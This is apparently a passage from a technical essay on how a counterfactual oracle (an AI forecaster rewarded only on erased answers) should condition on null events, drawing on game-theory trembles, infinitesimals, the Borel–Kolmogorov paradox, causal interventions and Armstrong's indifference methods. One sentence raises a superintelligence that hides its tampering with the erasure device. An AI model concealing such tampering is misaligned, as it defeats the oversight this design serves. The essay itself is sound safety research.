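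The oracle must be able to distinguish a supposition from an observation. Armstrong's predictor, with its special message for an erasure, could do this, but a language model that receives its condition as text may not be able to.

The two sets of beliefs also imply different values for bets. Suppose a bet pays $1 if the factory meets its target, and is called off unless the zeros appear. If they do appear, the bet is worth 70 cents under the answering beliefs but 10 cents under the learning beliefs. Under the learning beliefs, though, the zeros have a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁰, so paying 70 cents for the bet loses an average of 6 × 10⁻¹¹ dollars. Users who want to know about the ordinary world could easily accept that loss.

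The cut-off is harder to defend, because what it excludes depends on how finely the oracle divides its hypotheses. A wet summer with a probability of 0.3 is well above the cut-off of one in a million. If the oracle divides it into a million equally likely weather patterns, each has a probability of 3 in 10 million and falls below the cut-off. An oracle that left the dry summer undivided would then forecast 100 tonnes. The designer would have to decide which hypotheses belong together before applying any cut-off, and she can't do that from the probabilities alone.

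The answering beliefs are also hard to train, because real erasures by a 100-bit device would reward an answer of 0.1. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a method that might help, called effective disbelief. An agent that receives a fixed reward whenever some event happens will act as if that event were impossible, although its beliefs remain accurate. The method works only if the agent can't influence the event's probability. The oracle would receive a fixed reward whenever the device turned out to be faulty, so its answer would affect its reward only when the device worked and all the zeros came up by chance. The best answer would then be 0.7.

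Somebody would still have to identify the faults, which may be impossible if the "fault" is a superintelligence that hides its tampering. Also, with 100 bits, the answer would affect the reward only about once in 10³⁰ questions, so training would practically never include such a case.

The planning-world variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* doesn't need to erase any real answers, because people in the system's model always see a blank screen. The system has no records of people reacting to a blank screen, but it may have records of them receiving answers to unrelated questions. The paper suggests learning from those records instead, because the answers told people as little about the current question as a blank screen would.

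The paper also considers editing the model directly, if it contains a list of recognisable objects. For example, designers could add a barrier to the model around the system's computer, even though none exists in reality. They might also replace a possibly faulty device with a working one before the system computes its answer. They would need to find the device in the model and everything that depends on its condition, such as the electrical trouble at the factory.

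## Limits, small perturbations and infinitesimals

A designer who ranks explanations by hand needs a reason for the order she chooses. She can look for one by giving the null event a small positive probability, conditioning on it with the ratio formula, and seeing which explanation is most probable as the event's probability shrinks back to zero. Limit-based accounts work in this way, defining probability given a null event as the limit of ordinary conditional probabilities.

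### Comparing powers of ε

Let ε be a small positive number. We replace the oracle's prior P with an altered prior P_ε, which gives E a positive probability and returns to P as ε goes to zero. Suppose that for small ε

P_ε(E and ordinary) = aεᵐ and P_ε(E and bizarre) = bεⁿ,

where a and b are positive constants. The powers m and n, known as orders of ε, measure how fast each way of bringing about E dies out. Both probabilities are positive, so the ratio formula applies:

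P_ε(bizarre given E) = bεⁿ / (aεᵐ + bεⁿ) = b / (aεᵐ⁻ⁿ + b).

If m is less than n, the term aεᵐ⁻ⁿ grows without bound as ε shrinks, and the probability of the bizarre background goes to 0. If m is greater than n, the term vanishes and that probability goes to 1. If the two powers are equal, ε cancels and the probabilities of the backgrounds are in the ratio a to b. Passing the unchanged-background test therefore requires equal powers, with a and b in the same ratio as the prior probabilities of the two backgrounds.

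Several of the earlier devices fit this scheme. The table rounds the prior probability of a working device up to 1 and assumes that the faults shown are the only ones.

| What erases the answer | Ordinary way | Faulty way | Limiting probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| All k bits are 0 (ε = 2⁻ᵏ) | ε | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 |
| The k bits match a secret target (ε = 2⁻ᵏ) | ε | 10⁻⁹ε | 10⁻⁹ |
| The pointer stops within ε of either mark, perhaps with a worn bearing | 4ε | 4 × 10⁻⁹ε | 10⁻⁹ |
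| Two separate slips, or one fault, erase two answers | ε² | ε | 1 |

In the first row, the faulty way doesn't shrink, so n is 0 and the fault dominates. The third row gives the number that the rules for Popper functions left open. If the rim has length 1 and each mark is widened by ε on both sides, a working pointer has a 4ε chance of stopping near one of the marks. A worn bearing doubles the chance at the left mark and removes it at the right, so the total is still 4ε. The probability of the fault therefore stays at its prior of 10⁻⁹, and the oracle's answer about the factory is almost exactly 0.7.

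Perturbation doesn't help when the condition already has positive probability. A string of exactly 100 bits has a small but fixed chance of being all zeros, so the answer returns to 0.1 as the perturbation shrinks to zero. To get 0.7, the designer would also have to shrink the prior probability of a fault, and do so faster than the probability that a working device produces 100 zeros. This is equivalent to demoting bizarre hypotheses to a lower layer, and it also needs to be justified.

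The limit also ignores a and b whenever the powers differ, but they can matter for a real device, whose ε is not zero. Suppose the ordinary way has probability 10⁻⁶ε and the faulty way has probability ε². As ε approaches zero, the ordinary way becomes far more likely than the fault. But the two are equally likely when ε is 1 in 1,000,000, and the fault is a hundred times as likely when ε is 1 in 10,000. An oracle that answered from the limit would be wrong about a device with the larger ε.

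### Slips in games

Game theorists needed this method because players have to plan for moves that nobody is expected to make. Hammond (1992), in *Elementary Non-Archimedean Representations of Probability for Decision Theory and Games*, gives an example with two players who always receive the same payoff. The first can stop the game, which gives each player 1, or pass the move to the second, who chooses whether each gets 2 or 0. Suppose the second player plans to choose 0, and the first therefore stops. These plans form a Nash equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing only her own. The second player's absurd plan doesn't affect her payoff when the first player stops, because her turn never comes. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what she should believe if it does come, since that event has probability zero.

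Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, handled such cases by assuming that players sometimes make mistakes, or "tremble", so that every possible move has at least a tiny probability. If the first player passes by mistake with probability ε, the absurd plan lowers the second player's average payoff by 2ε, which gives her a reason to drop it.

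*Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) made players' beliefs an explicit part of the solution. In a sequential equilibrium, each player's plan must be optimal from every point where she might have to move, given what she would believe there about the game so far. Those beliefs must be the limits of beliefs that follow from Bayes' rule when every move has a positive probability.

This condition often allows many different beliefs. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (Milchtaich, 2026) discusses a game in which the first player is supposed to leave but could also go left or right. The second player learns only that the first has stayed. If the first player goes left by mistake with probability ε and right with probability ε², then as ε goes to 0 the second player becomes certain that the first went left. Swapping the two probabilities makes her certain that the first went right, and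 making them equal leaves her undecided. Sequential equilibrium permits all of these beliefs, and Milchtaich objects that players' choices may then depend on beliefs that are "largely arbitrary".

Economists still choose how fast the probabilities of different slips shrink to zero in order to support the beliefs they need. For example, *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) considers sellers who have received good or bad news about the quality of their goods, and explains how a buyer could interpret a price that no seller was supposed to quote. Slips after good news become negligible compared with slips after bad news, so in the limit the buyer is certain that the seller had bad news. If the probabilities of both kinds of slip had shrunk at the same rate, the buyer would still have given good news some probability.

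Sequential equilibrium permits some beliefs that are hard to take seriously. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025), a player tries a risky option and then returns to the safe one. The other player may treat this as evidence that the experiment succeeded, even though going back after a success is worse for the first player whatever happens next. The trembles used to define sequential equilibrium don't exclude this belief. The paper adds a requirement, based on what the players want, that beliefs be "reasonable", and proves that exactly one such system of beliefs is then consistent with any given set of strategies.

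Milchtaich accepts a choice only if it is optimal under every admissible explanation of how the game reached that point, rather than under a single belief. An explanation is a set of unexpected moves, or slips, and it is admissible if the point would be unreachable with any one of them left out. An explanation with two slips and another with only one can both be admissible, as long as the single slip isn't one of the two. The rule therefore doesn't count slips, whereas comparing powers of ε would favour the single slip if all slips were equally rare.

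An equilibrium of this cautious kind doesn't always exist, and Milchtaich then leaves some of the players' moves unspecified. An oracle built on the same principle might report a range of 0.1 to 0.7 for the factory, to cover every possible value of the fault's share of the probability. A user who would cancel an order only if the factory's chance fell below 0.05 could keep the order, but the range wouldn't settle the decision for a user whose limit was 0.5.

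### A slip or a different kind of player

Models with trembles explain a surprising move as an accident by a player with the expected payoffs. The move could also show that the player has different payoffs. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, consider a game in which the first player goes left because the second threatens a reply to going right that would be foolish given the payoffs. Trembles would rule out this threat.

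Fudenberg and colleagues then add a probability ε that the payoffs are quite different. The first player knows which payoffs apply, but the second doesn't. Under the different payoffs, the first player goes right, and the second player's best reply is to carry out the threat that had looked foolish. She gets to move only in that case, so she should carry it out however small ε is. Once she sees the unexpected move, she should be nearly certain that the different payoffs apply, even if that was very unlikely at the start.

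Fudenberg and colleagues prove that doubts of this kind can justify every equilibrium in which players don't randomise, if a player's opponents may know more than she does about her payoffs. Such doubts can't justify some of these equilibria if each player's extra information concerns only her own payoffs. How players can reasonably interpret a surprise therefore depends on what they could have known in advance.

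Comparing orders of ε makes the disagreement precise. Suppose a different kind of player exists with probability ε and always makes the surprising move, while a normal player makes it by mistake with probability δ. After the surprising move, the odds of a different player against a mistake are roughly ε to δ. As ε goes to 0, the probability of a different player tends to 1 if δ is ε², and to 0 if δ is √ε. The faulty device corresponds to the different player, and 100 zeros from a working device correspond to the mistake. Shrinking both probabilities doesn't settle which explanation is right unless we know something about how fast they shrink relative to each other.

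*Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments* (2013) allows a player who faces a null event to blame it on a mistake by Nature rather than by an opponent, where Nature makes the chance moves in the game. Players can also disagree about which mistakes are more likely. An oracle and its users could likewise disagree about why a null erasure had happened without either side breaking a rule of probability.

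### Exploring with real probabilities

Agent foundations, the theoretical study of how reasoning agents could work, uses trembles that really happen. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses an agent that chooses between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar note and already knows that it will take the five. Conditioning on taking the ten gives 0/0. A small doubt about its hardware makes the probability defined, but the agent would then explain taking the ten by something bizarre, as in the earlier cosmic-ray case.

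Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each action with some small probability regardless of what it prefers. If the agent explores one time in 100, and the relevant kind of damage has a probability of one in a trillion, an unusual action is ten billion times as likely to come from exploration as from damage. The agent also observes what actually follows the action, which it could not do with an imagined perturbation.

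Exploration works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. Otherwise it can treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its normal choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure what it will do next. Unpredictable erasures serve the same purpose for an oracle.

Even so, exploration can be misleading. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. If the applicant stole only as a rare, unpredictable experiment, the theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or would regard it as a one-off anomaly. An applicant with a settled habit of stealing wouldn't get the job. Similarly, a random erasure shows what an oracle's users do when they unexpectedly lose one answer, but if they routinely ignored the oracle,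 competitors and suppliers would find out and plan accordingly. A forecast for a random erasure could therefore be badly wrong for users who routinely ignore the oracle.

### Calculating with infinitesimals

Hammond writes trembles as infinitesimal probabilities instead of taking a limit. A positive infinitesimal is greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. Hammond starts with the ordinary numbers and one infinitesimal ε, and adds everything that can be built from them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. E can then have a positive probability that is smaller than every ordinary positive probability, and the ratio formula works as usual.

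Suppose that "working device and erasure" has probability ε, and "fault and erasure" has probability 3ε². Then

P(fault given E) = 3ε² / (ε + 3ε²) = 3ε / (1 + 3ε),

which is itself infinitesimal. The oracle's answer about the factory is 0.7 minus 0.6 times this amount. The nearest ordinary number is 0.7, as it would be if we took a limit. Powers of ε decide the comparison in the same way, except that the fault keeps a trace of probability where a limit would leave it with none.

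The fault's infinitesimal probability can matter later. Suppose the oracle then considers an inspection result that has probability ε² if the device works and is certain if it is faulty. The ordinary explanation now has a weight of ε × ε² = ε³, against 3ε² for the fault, so the fault is infinitely more likely. An oracle that had rounded the fault's probability down to zero after the first step could not reach this conclusion without going back to the perturbed prior and taking a new limit for both conditions together.

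Hammond also wants the separate probabilities of independent events to determine their joint probability, as in ordinary probability theory. Infinitesimals allow this because they can be multiplied. If one slip has probability ε and an independent one has ε², both happen with probability ε³. Ranking the two slips alone isn't enough to determine where their combination ranks. Ranked layers and trembles are closely related, and *Lexicographic probabilities and equilibrium refinements* shows how to translate between them when there are finitely many states, but Hammond considers layers too limited to describe games with several independent chance moves.

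The designer still has to choose the powers of ε. She couldn't find out by inspection that a jam has probability ε² rather than ε, because both are smaller than any frequency she could measure. She could argue that a jam needs two independent failures while a working pointer needs one coincidence, but this would support ε² only if each failure were infinitely unlikely, which is no easier to believe here than it was with ranked layers.

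### Two answers on one meridian

When the possible outcomes form a continuous range, a third way to make a null event slightly possible is to surround it with a region of positive probability, condition on that region, and then shrink it. On the dial, this means replacing a point with shorter and shorter arcs. The method seems to work there, but it can fail on a sphere, as the mathematicians Émile Borel and Andrei Kolmogorov observed.

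Suppose an object is equally likely to be anywhere on the Earth's surface, and we learn that it lies on the Greenwich meridian, which runs from pole to pole. How likely is it to be within 30 degrees of the equator?

One approach is to surround the meridian with a thin wedge, made up of all the points whose longitude is within a small angle of zero. The wedge is widest at the equator and narrows to a point at each pole. Its width at latitude φ is proportional to cos φ, so the share of its area within 30 degrees of the equator is

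∫ cos φ dφ from −30° to 30°, divided by ∫ cos φ dφ from −90° to 90°,

which is (½ + ½) / (1 + 1) = 1/2. This share is the same however thin the wedge is.

The other approach is to take every point within a small distance of the meridian, measured along the ground. This gives a thin strip with the same width at every latitude, so its area is spread evenly along its length. The stretch within 30 degrees of the equator covers 60 of the meridian's 180 degrees, so its share of the strip's area approaches 1/3 as the strip gets thinner.

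The wedge and the strip shrink to the same line but give different answers, which is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Both calculations use the same prior and the same set of places where the object could be, and differ only in the neighbourhood that shrinks to the line.

The same problem arises in flat spaces. In *The lion in the attic*, Bungert and Wacker (2020) take two independent quantities X and Y, each with a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. X + Y = 0 is equivalent to Y/X = −1 except when X is zero, which has probability zero. Yet conditioning on the sum makes values of X near zero the most likely, while conditioning on the ratio makes them very unlikely. Other descriptions of the line X + Y = 0 can give almost any distribution along it.

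Bungert and Wacker propose neighbourhoods of constant width as the standard choice, unless the user cares about a particular measured quantity such as the ratio. This gives one answer for any smooth shape, but the width depends on the units and coordinates used to measure distance. Someone who treats the ratio as the basic coordinate will draw a different band, which has constant width in that coordinate.

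### The mechanism decides

One way to resolve the paradox is to ask how we learned that the object was on the meridian. *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Trésor and Lukashchuk, 2025) makes a measure of distance part of the model. If a device locates the meridian with an error in metres along the ground, the strip contains the points it could not distinguish from the meridian, and 1/3 is correct. If the error is a distance on a flat map that draws all meridians parallel, the wedge contains those points, and the answer is 1/2.

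They tested this with simulated measurements of an object's orientation. In one version, an instrument selected cases by an angle in space, as a camera might. In the other, it selected them by the reading on a rotating axis. For each level of noise, they ran 2,000 trials and checked how often a 90% interval for a second angle contained the true value. The intervals had the right coverage when the analysis used the same notion of distance as the instrument. Each notion could give the wrong coverage with the other instrument, and the error grew with the noise.

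The best argument for the perturbation approach is that a perturbation involves a specific mechanism by which E could happen, and people can examine a mechanism. An engineer can find out how wide the mark is and whether a worn bearing affects the chance of hitting it. An answer based on these findings is better founded than one based on a number the designer wrote into a Popper function.

But the answer changes with the mechanism. Suppose that the pointer turns continuously, and that the oracle must suppose it is exactly at a mark at noon. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a power surge, which would make the pointer turn 1,000 times faster and reduce the factory's chance of meeting its target from 0.7 to 0.1. We can make the event possible in two ways:

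- A sensor reads the pointer's position at noon and accepts anything within ε of the mark. The pointer is equally likely to be in this arc at any speed, so a surge keeps its probability of 1 in 1,000, and the oracle answers 0.6994.
- A sensor trips if the pointer crosses the mark during the last ε seconds before noon. A pointer that turns 1,000 times faster is 1,000 times as likely to do so, which makes a surge about as likely as not. The oracle answers about 0.40.

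Both mechanisms shrink to "the pointer is at the mark at noon". The first passes the unchanged-background test and the second fails it badly.

*The Borel-Kolmogorov paradox is your paradox too* (Meehan and Zhang, 2020) describes a real case from physics with the same structure. A particle moves at random, and physicists want to know its likely velocity given that it is at a certain point at time zero. Allowing a little leeway in position leaves the velocity's distribution unchanged, but allowing it in time makes high velocities more likely, because a fast particle is more likely to cross the point in any short interval. This case gives a reason to prefer leeway in time, since only that version matches the long-run share of crossings at which the particle is moving fast.

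Meehan and Zhang argue that no mathematical formalism avoids the problem. For any answer that a limit gives in their main example, some Popper function gives the same answer. With infinitesimals, the result depends on an ultrafilter, a mathematical device that determines how infinitely many tiny probabilities add up. They conclude that the probability has a definite value, but that the usual description of the set-up leaves out the physical facts that fix it.

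A simple calculation shows how much the missing information can matter. Let Q be any way the world might be in which E has positive probability, and mix a little of it into a prior P under which E is null:

P_ε = (1 − ε)P + εQ.

For every A, the ratio formula then gives

P_ε(A given E) = εQ(A and E) / εQ(E) = Q(A given E).

The ε cancels before we take any limit, and P drops out too, so the answer depends only on Q. If Q agrees with P except for a glitch in the eraser that is equally likely on every background, the oracle keeps its ordinary beliefs, but if Q describes a staged world, the oracle's answer describes that world. The perturbation is vanishingly small in both cases, so we can't judge its effect on the answer from its size.

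Data can sometimes help to choose between mechanisms. Trésor and Lukashchuk compared several notions of distance on measurements of ancient magnetism in rocks, where researchers disagree about which notion is right. Notions that accounted for the sphere's curvature predicted new measurements slightly better on average than a flat map did, and were more accurate at 7 of the 11 sites. This evidence is weak, but a designer can't collect even this much about an erasure that never happens.

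### Naming the alternatives

Another test for an oracle's answers to null conditions is conglomerability, which Popper functions can violate. A partition is a set of alternatives of which exactly one must be true. If an oracle gives A a probability between 0.2 and 0.3 whichever alternative in a partition it supposes, conglomerability requires it to give A a probability in that range before supposing any of them. *The qualitative paradox of non-conglomerability* shows that similar violations arise even if we only compare which of two claims is more likely, without assigning numbers.

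The meridians show why the test is useful. Together they cover the globe, if we ignore the poles. Half of the Earth's surface lies within 30 degrees of the equator, so the object has a 1/2 chance of being there before we learn its meridian. If every meridian gave a chance of 1/3, learning the object's meridian would lower the chance from 1/2 to 1/3, whichever meridian it was. The wedges avoid this because they give 1/2 on every meridian.

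The Greenwich meridian also belongs to other families of lines, so this doesn't settle the matter in favour of wedges. Together with the meridian opposite, it forms a full circle, and we can cover the globe with circles parallel to that one, as lines of latitude are parallel to the equator. For the averages over this family to be correct, with probabilities that change smoothly from one circle to the next, we have to spread the probability evenly along each circle. This gives a probability of 1/3 for the part within 30 degrees of the equator. The answer for the same line therefore depends on which family we use.

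The account that Easwaran discusses can give both answers because it makes conditional probability depend on the partition as well as on the event. "Given that the object is on this meridian, out of all the meridians" and "given that it is on this circle, out of all the parallel circles" are different questions with different answers. *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) similarly recommends conditioning on the value of a named quantity, such as longitude, rather than on a bare null event. Most working statisticians already do this when they condition on an exact measurement.

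For the dial, the natural partition is the set of points where the pointer could stop. Conglomerability over this partition rules out the oracle that gave a worn bearing a probability of 0.9 at every point on the left, because its answers average about 0.45, far above the prior of 10⁻⁹.

The test has a loophole, because changing the answer at a single point doesn't affect the average. An oracle could pass with sensible answers at every other point on the rim and a probability of 0.9 for a fault at the marked one. Requiring similar answers at nearby points would close the loophole. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), Kolmogorov was content to specify a partition into null events, but Borel wanted to know how someone would carry out the measurement, with real alternatives of positive probability. Borel's demand would also close the loophole. For the dial,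 those alternatives are the short arcs that a sensor can tell apart. If the oracle's answer for the mark has to be the limit of its answers for these arcs, it can't treat the mark as a special case.

A query could therefore state both the partition and the instrument. For example, a user could ask the oracle to suppose that the pointer stopped at this mark, out of all the points on the rim, as read by a sensor with a smaller and smaller error. Meehan and Zhang mention the objection that making probability relative to a partition only stipulates that it depends on the partition, without explaining why. When the partition comes from a real device, the device can explain the dependence because it determines what could have happened instead. The stipulation is harder to defend when a user asks only what would happen if nobody read the answer, because many devices and sets of alternatives fit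 that question.

In the planning-world variant, erasures happen only in the system's model, so there is no actual device to examine. The designer would have to invent a mechanism and then shrink its probability to zero. If she invented one that is equally likely on every background, such as an independent glitch in the eraser, the oracle would keep its ordinary beliefs about the factory, because she had chosen a mechanism that carries no information about it.

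## Intervening on the event, or acting as if it had happened

A designer who invents a mechanism so that an erasure carries no information has nearly stopped conditioning. She can stop entirely by having the oracle predict what would follow if something made E happen and left everything before it unchanged. Researchers on causality call such a change an intervention and write it do(E), to distinguish it from "given E". For example, someone who sees a low reading on a barometer should expect rain, but someone who pushes the needle down to the same reading should expect whatever weather she expected before.

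### Cutting an event off from its causes

The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out rules for intervening on a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each quantity and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Soares and Fallenstein describe the procedure for an agent's action, but it works the same way for an erasure. We find the node for E, cut the arrows leading into it, set it to "happened", and follow the consequences along the remaining arrows.

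Let H be a background hypothesis and F the event the user asks about. H may influence both E and F, and E may influence F. The probability of all three together is

P(H) × P(E given H) × P(F given H and E).

The middle factor represents the arrow from H to E. Cutting the arrow removes this factor, because E now happens whatever H is. Adding up over the backgrounds gives

P(F given do(E)) = Σ_H P(H) × P(F given H and E).

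Conditioning keeps the middle factor, P(E given H), and divides by P(E), so each background has the weight P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E). Intervention leaves each weight at P(H), so it always passes the unchanged-background test. The intervention formula is correct only if the background hypotheses cover everything that influences both E and F, and if E doesn't influence the background.

For the device that may be faulty, the formula gives 0.7 − 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is the answer the test requires. The formula doesn't include the number of bits, k, so the answer is the same for 20 bits as for a million.

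| What erases the answer | Answer by conditioning | Answer by intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits, all zeros | 0.69994 | 0.7 |
| 33 bits, all zeros | 0.42 | 0.7 |
| 100 bits, all zeros | 0.10 | 0.7 |
| 100 bits that match a secret target | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A power cut, three times as likely in a wet summer | 77.5 tonnes | 88 tonnes |

Conditioning and intervening agree about the secret target because a faulty device is exactly as unlikely to match it as a working one. There is therefore no arrow from the device's condition to E for an intervention to cut. Heitzig makes a similar point about an oracle's own reports. If somebody hands the predictor a hypothetical report, the two methods give the same answer, and they differ only when the predictor also models the process that produces its reports.

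An oracle that intervenes can still recognise a broken device, because it learns from observations by Bayes' rule and uses do(E) only for suppositions.

Intervention can also handle events with probability zero. In the causal models that Bengio and colleagues use, a fixed function determines each variable from its direct causes and some independent noise. The function for F has an output for every input, including an erasure with probability zero, so P(F given H and E) has a value where the ratio formula gives 0/0. But we cannot use records to check whether the function is right about an input that never occurs.

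*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the counterfactual oracle as a twin network, a diagram with two copies of the world. The reward depends only on the counterfactual copy, where nobody reads the answer, though people may read it in the actual copy. The copies in a twin network normally share their background, as the unchanged-background test requires. Training on real erasures doesn't quite reproduce this diagram, because it rewards the answer that conditioning gives.

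A user can also ask about a particular case after the fact, such as how large this year's harvest would have been if the forecast had vanished. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) gives Pearl's recipe for such questions, which is to infer the background from what happened, replace the event, and run the same mechanism forward. Suppose the cooperative's forecast did not vanish. This is slight evidence against a wet summer, and raises the probability of a dry one from 0.7 to 0.7004. The oracle then supposes the erasure without treating it as evidence about the summer, and its answer rises by about 17 kilograms, to 88.02 tonnes.

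### Small miracles and remarkable coincidences

The philosopher David Lewis reached a similar result without causal graphs. On his account, "if E had happened, F would have happened" is true if, among the possible worlds where E happens, F holds in those most similar to ours. *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979) ranks the criteria for similarity. The most important is avoiding large, widespread violations of our laws of nature. The second is matching our history exactly over as large a region of space and time as possible, and the third is avoiding small, local violations. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing.

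In Lewis's example, President Nixon has a button that launches nuclear missiles. In the nearest world in which he presses it, history matches ours until shortly beforehand. Then a few extra neurons fire in his brain, violating our laws of nature. The laws hold from then on, and the missiles launch. Kit Fine had objected that a world in which the signal failed in the wire would be far more like ours, since it would have no war. Lewis replied that this second small miracle would not restore an exact match, because Nixon would still remember pressing the button and his fingerprint would still be on it. Removing every such trace would take a large, widespread miracle.

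For the oracle, a small miracle just before the draw would erase the answer and leave the device and the factory's power supply as they were. The oracle doesn't know which world is actual, so it moves each candidate world's probability to the nearest world with an erasure. Lewis introduced this operation in 1976 and called it imaging. If the nearest erasure world always has the same background as the world it replaces, imaging keeps each background's prior probability and agrees with the intervention formula.

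The miracle may still be a fault. If 100 separate bits have to change, getting zeros from a working device might take 100 small violations of law, while jamming it might take only one. Lewis's ordering could therefore favour a jam. Because this jam begins moments before the draw, it doesn't involve the electrical trouble that usually causes faults, so the answer for the factory stays at 0.7 unless the jam itself does harm, which would lower it.

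If the laws leave room for chance, 100 zeros don't violate them. Lewis dealt with such cases in postscripts published in 1986. He worried that after Nixon pressed the button, chance events might wipe out every trace and return history to its actual course without any miracle. He therefore held that a remarkable coincidence, which he called a quasi-miracle, makes a world less similar to ours, much as a miracle does. If a monkey typing at random produces a long philosophical dissertation, that is a quasi-miracle, but an equally long jumble is not, even though that exact jumble was just as improbable. The difference is that the dissertation looks like the work of a quite different process.

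By this standard, 100 zeros from a working device are a quasi-miracle, unlike a particular jumbled string of 100 bits, because they look like the output of a broken device. Bayes' rule agrees about which strings should arouse suspicion, since it takes into account how well another process would explain them. Lewis's treatment of coincidences is therefore a further reason to suppose that the device jammed when the query stipulates the zeros.

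The idea is controversial. If a fair coin were tossed a million times, it might land heads every time, since that sequence is as likely as any other. Yet people ordinarily accept that it would not, and on Lewis's account the two claims contradict each other. Lewis, and later J. Robert G. Williams, denied that it might. Dodd's *Quasi-miracles, typicality, and counterfactuals* rejects their solutions and argues that we should either give up the everyday claim that it would not or deny that the two claims contradict each other. An oracle that answers in probabilities can avoid this dispute by giving the run of heads a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, without saying whether it "would" or "might" occur.

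Elga raises a more serious difficulty in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, arguing that Lewis's ordering often fails to keep the past fixed. In his example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at eight o'clock, and five minutes later it has cooked. If we make a tiny change to the state of the world at that later time and trace the laws backwards, we can get a world with almost exactly our future, but with a past in which disorder fell instead of rising and Gretta never cracked the egg. This world needs only a small miracle and matches ours over a vast region, so it is very similar by Lewis's standards. An oracle that applied those standards literally could still end up with a bizarre past.

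Dorr's *Against Counterfactual Miracles* starts from a puzzle about determinism. Suppose the distant past and the laws settle everything that happens now. Then if you had blinked once more than you did, either the distant past would have been different or the laws would have failed. Lewis accepts a brief failure of the laws, called a miracle, and Dorr argues against this view. Without miracles, if an erasure had happened, history would have been different all the way back. The designer then has to assume that the differences are too slight to affect the device or the factory.

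### Choosing the graph and the place to cut

A causal graph with arrows that run only forwards in time avoids Elga's problem, but someone has to supply the graph. As *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* notes, observations alone generally can't determine what an intervention would do. Suppose records show that erasures and factory shutdowns tend to occur together. Electrical trouble might cause both, or the erasure signal might reach the factory's control system and stop the machines. Intervening on the erasure gives a probability of 0.7 in the first case. In the second, it gives 0.1, assuming that is the probability after a shutdown.

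Bengio and colleagues deal with such doubts by giving every causal model in their framework a positive prior probability, higher for models with shorter descriptions, and updating these probabilities on the data. An oracle that gave the control-system explanation a probability of 0.2 would answer 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. Some models fit every possible observation equally well, so their relative weights depend only on the prior. Their example is a mass in kilograms and the same mass in pounds, where either number could be the "cause" of the other. Intervening to change the number of kilograms changes the number of pounds in one model but not in the other.

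Even with the right graph, the designer has to choose where to intervene. In one possible chain, electrical trouble produces 100 zeros, the zeros trigger a deletion program, the program blanks the screen, and the user learns nothing. If she intervenes on the electrical trouble, the factory is affected too, and the answer is 0.1. If she intervenes on the zeros or the blank screen, the power supply is unaffected. If she intervenes on the user's ignorance, the answer may still be on the screen, with the user somehow failing to take it in.

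Where the cut is made also determines what people in the supposed world can see. An operator who sees 100 zeros will reason by Bayes' rule and become almost certain of a fault, even though the oracle gives a fault in that world a probability of only 10⁻⁹. If she closes the factory for an inspection half the time, lowering its chance of meeting the target from 0.7 to 0.2, the oracle's answer is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. This answer passes the unchanged-background test, because the operator's mistake is an effect of E. Cutting at the blank screen hides the zeros, though an unexplained blank screen may itself cause some alarm. Armstrong's two-stage signal, which disguises a rare failure as a common one, would also help.

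Soares and Fallenstein object that a system embedded in the world may have no single node on which to intervene. An agent's actions arise from many transistors rather than from one basic event. We could draw an action as a single node, but some actions take more computation than others and may overheat the machine, which a graph without the transistors could miss. An oracle's answer raises the same difficulty if it exists as signals, cached files and backups on hundreds of machines. Making the answer vanish then requires many physical changes, and an intervention that makes only some of them may leave a copy for people to find.

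Causal graphs can also leave out logical connections. Soares and Fallenstein describe two identical, deterministic agents that each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, they get 2 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the defector gets 3. Intervening on one agent's choice doesn't change the other's, so if the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. Both agents therefore defect and get 1 each, although their choices had to match and they would have got 2 each by cooperating.

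An erasure device could have a twin as well. Suppose it produces its bits with a deterministic program, and the factory plans its shifts by running the same program with the same starting number, so the two outputs must be equal. An intervention that sets only the erasure device's bits to zero describes a world in which one calculation has two results. That may be the right world to ask about if the user wants the factory left alone. But if the query is about the program's output, the factory's plans should change too, and the graph needs a node for the shared calculation.

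### A signal through a noisy gas

Armstrong proposed a way to make an AI act on a supposition without editing its model of the world or giving it a false belief. He imagines a signal travelling along a wire through a noisy gas. The signal nearly always arrives intact, but very rarely the gas molecules happen to move in a way that erases it and writes a random signal in its place. Armstrong calls this a thermodynamic miracle. Let X be the event that a thermodynamic miracle happens at one particular place and time.

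The AI's utility, the quantity it tries to maximise, equals a constant C in every world without the miracle. If the miracle happens, utility depends in the normal way on what the AI does. Let u(a) be the expected utility of action a given X. The overall expected utility is then

P(not X) × C + P(X) × u(a).

If the AI can't influence whether X happens, the first term is the same for every action, whatever the value of C, and P(X) only rescales the second. The best action is therefore the one with the highest u(a), however small P(X) is, as long as it isn't zero. The AI acts as if X were certain to happen, even though it knows X almost certainly won't. The counterfactual oracle's reward is the special case in which C is zero and X is the erasure.

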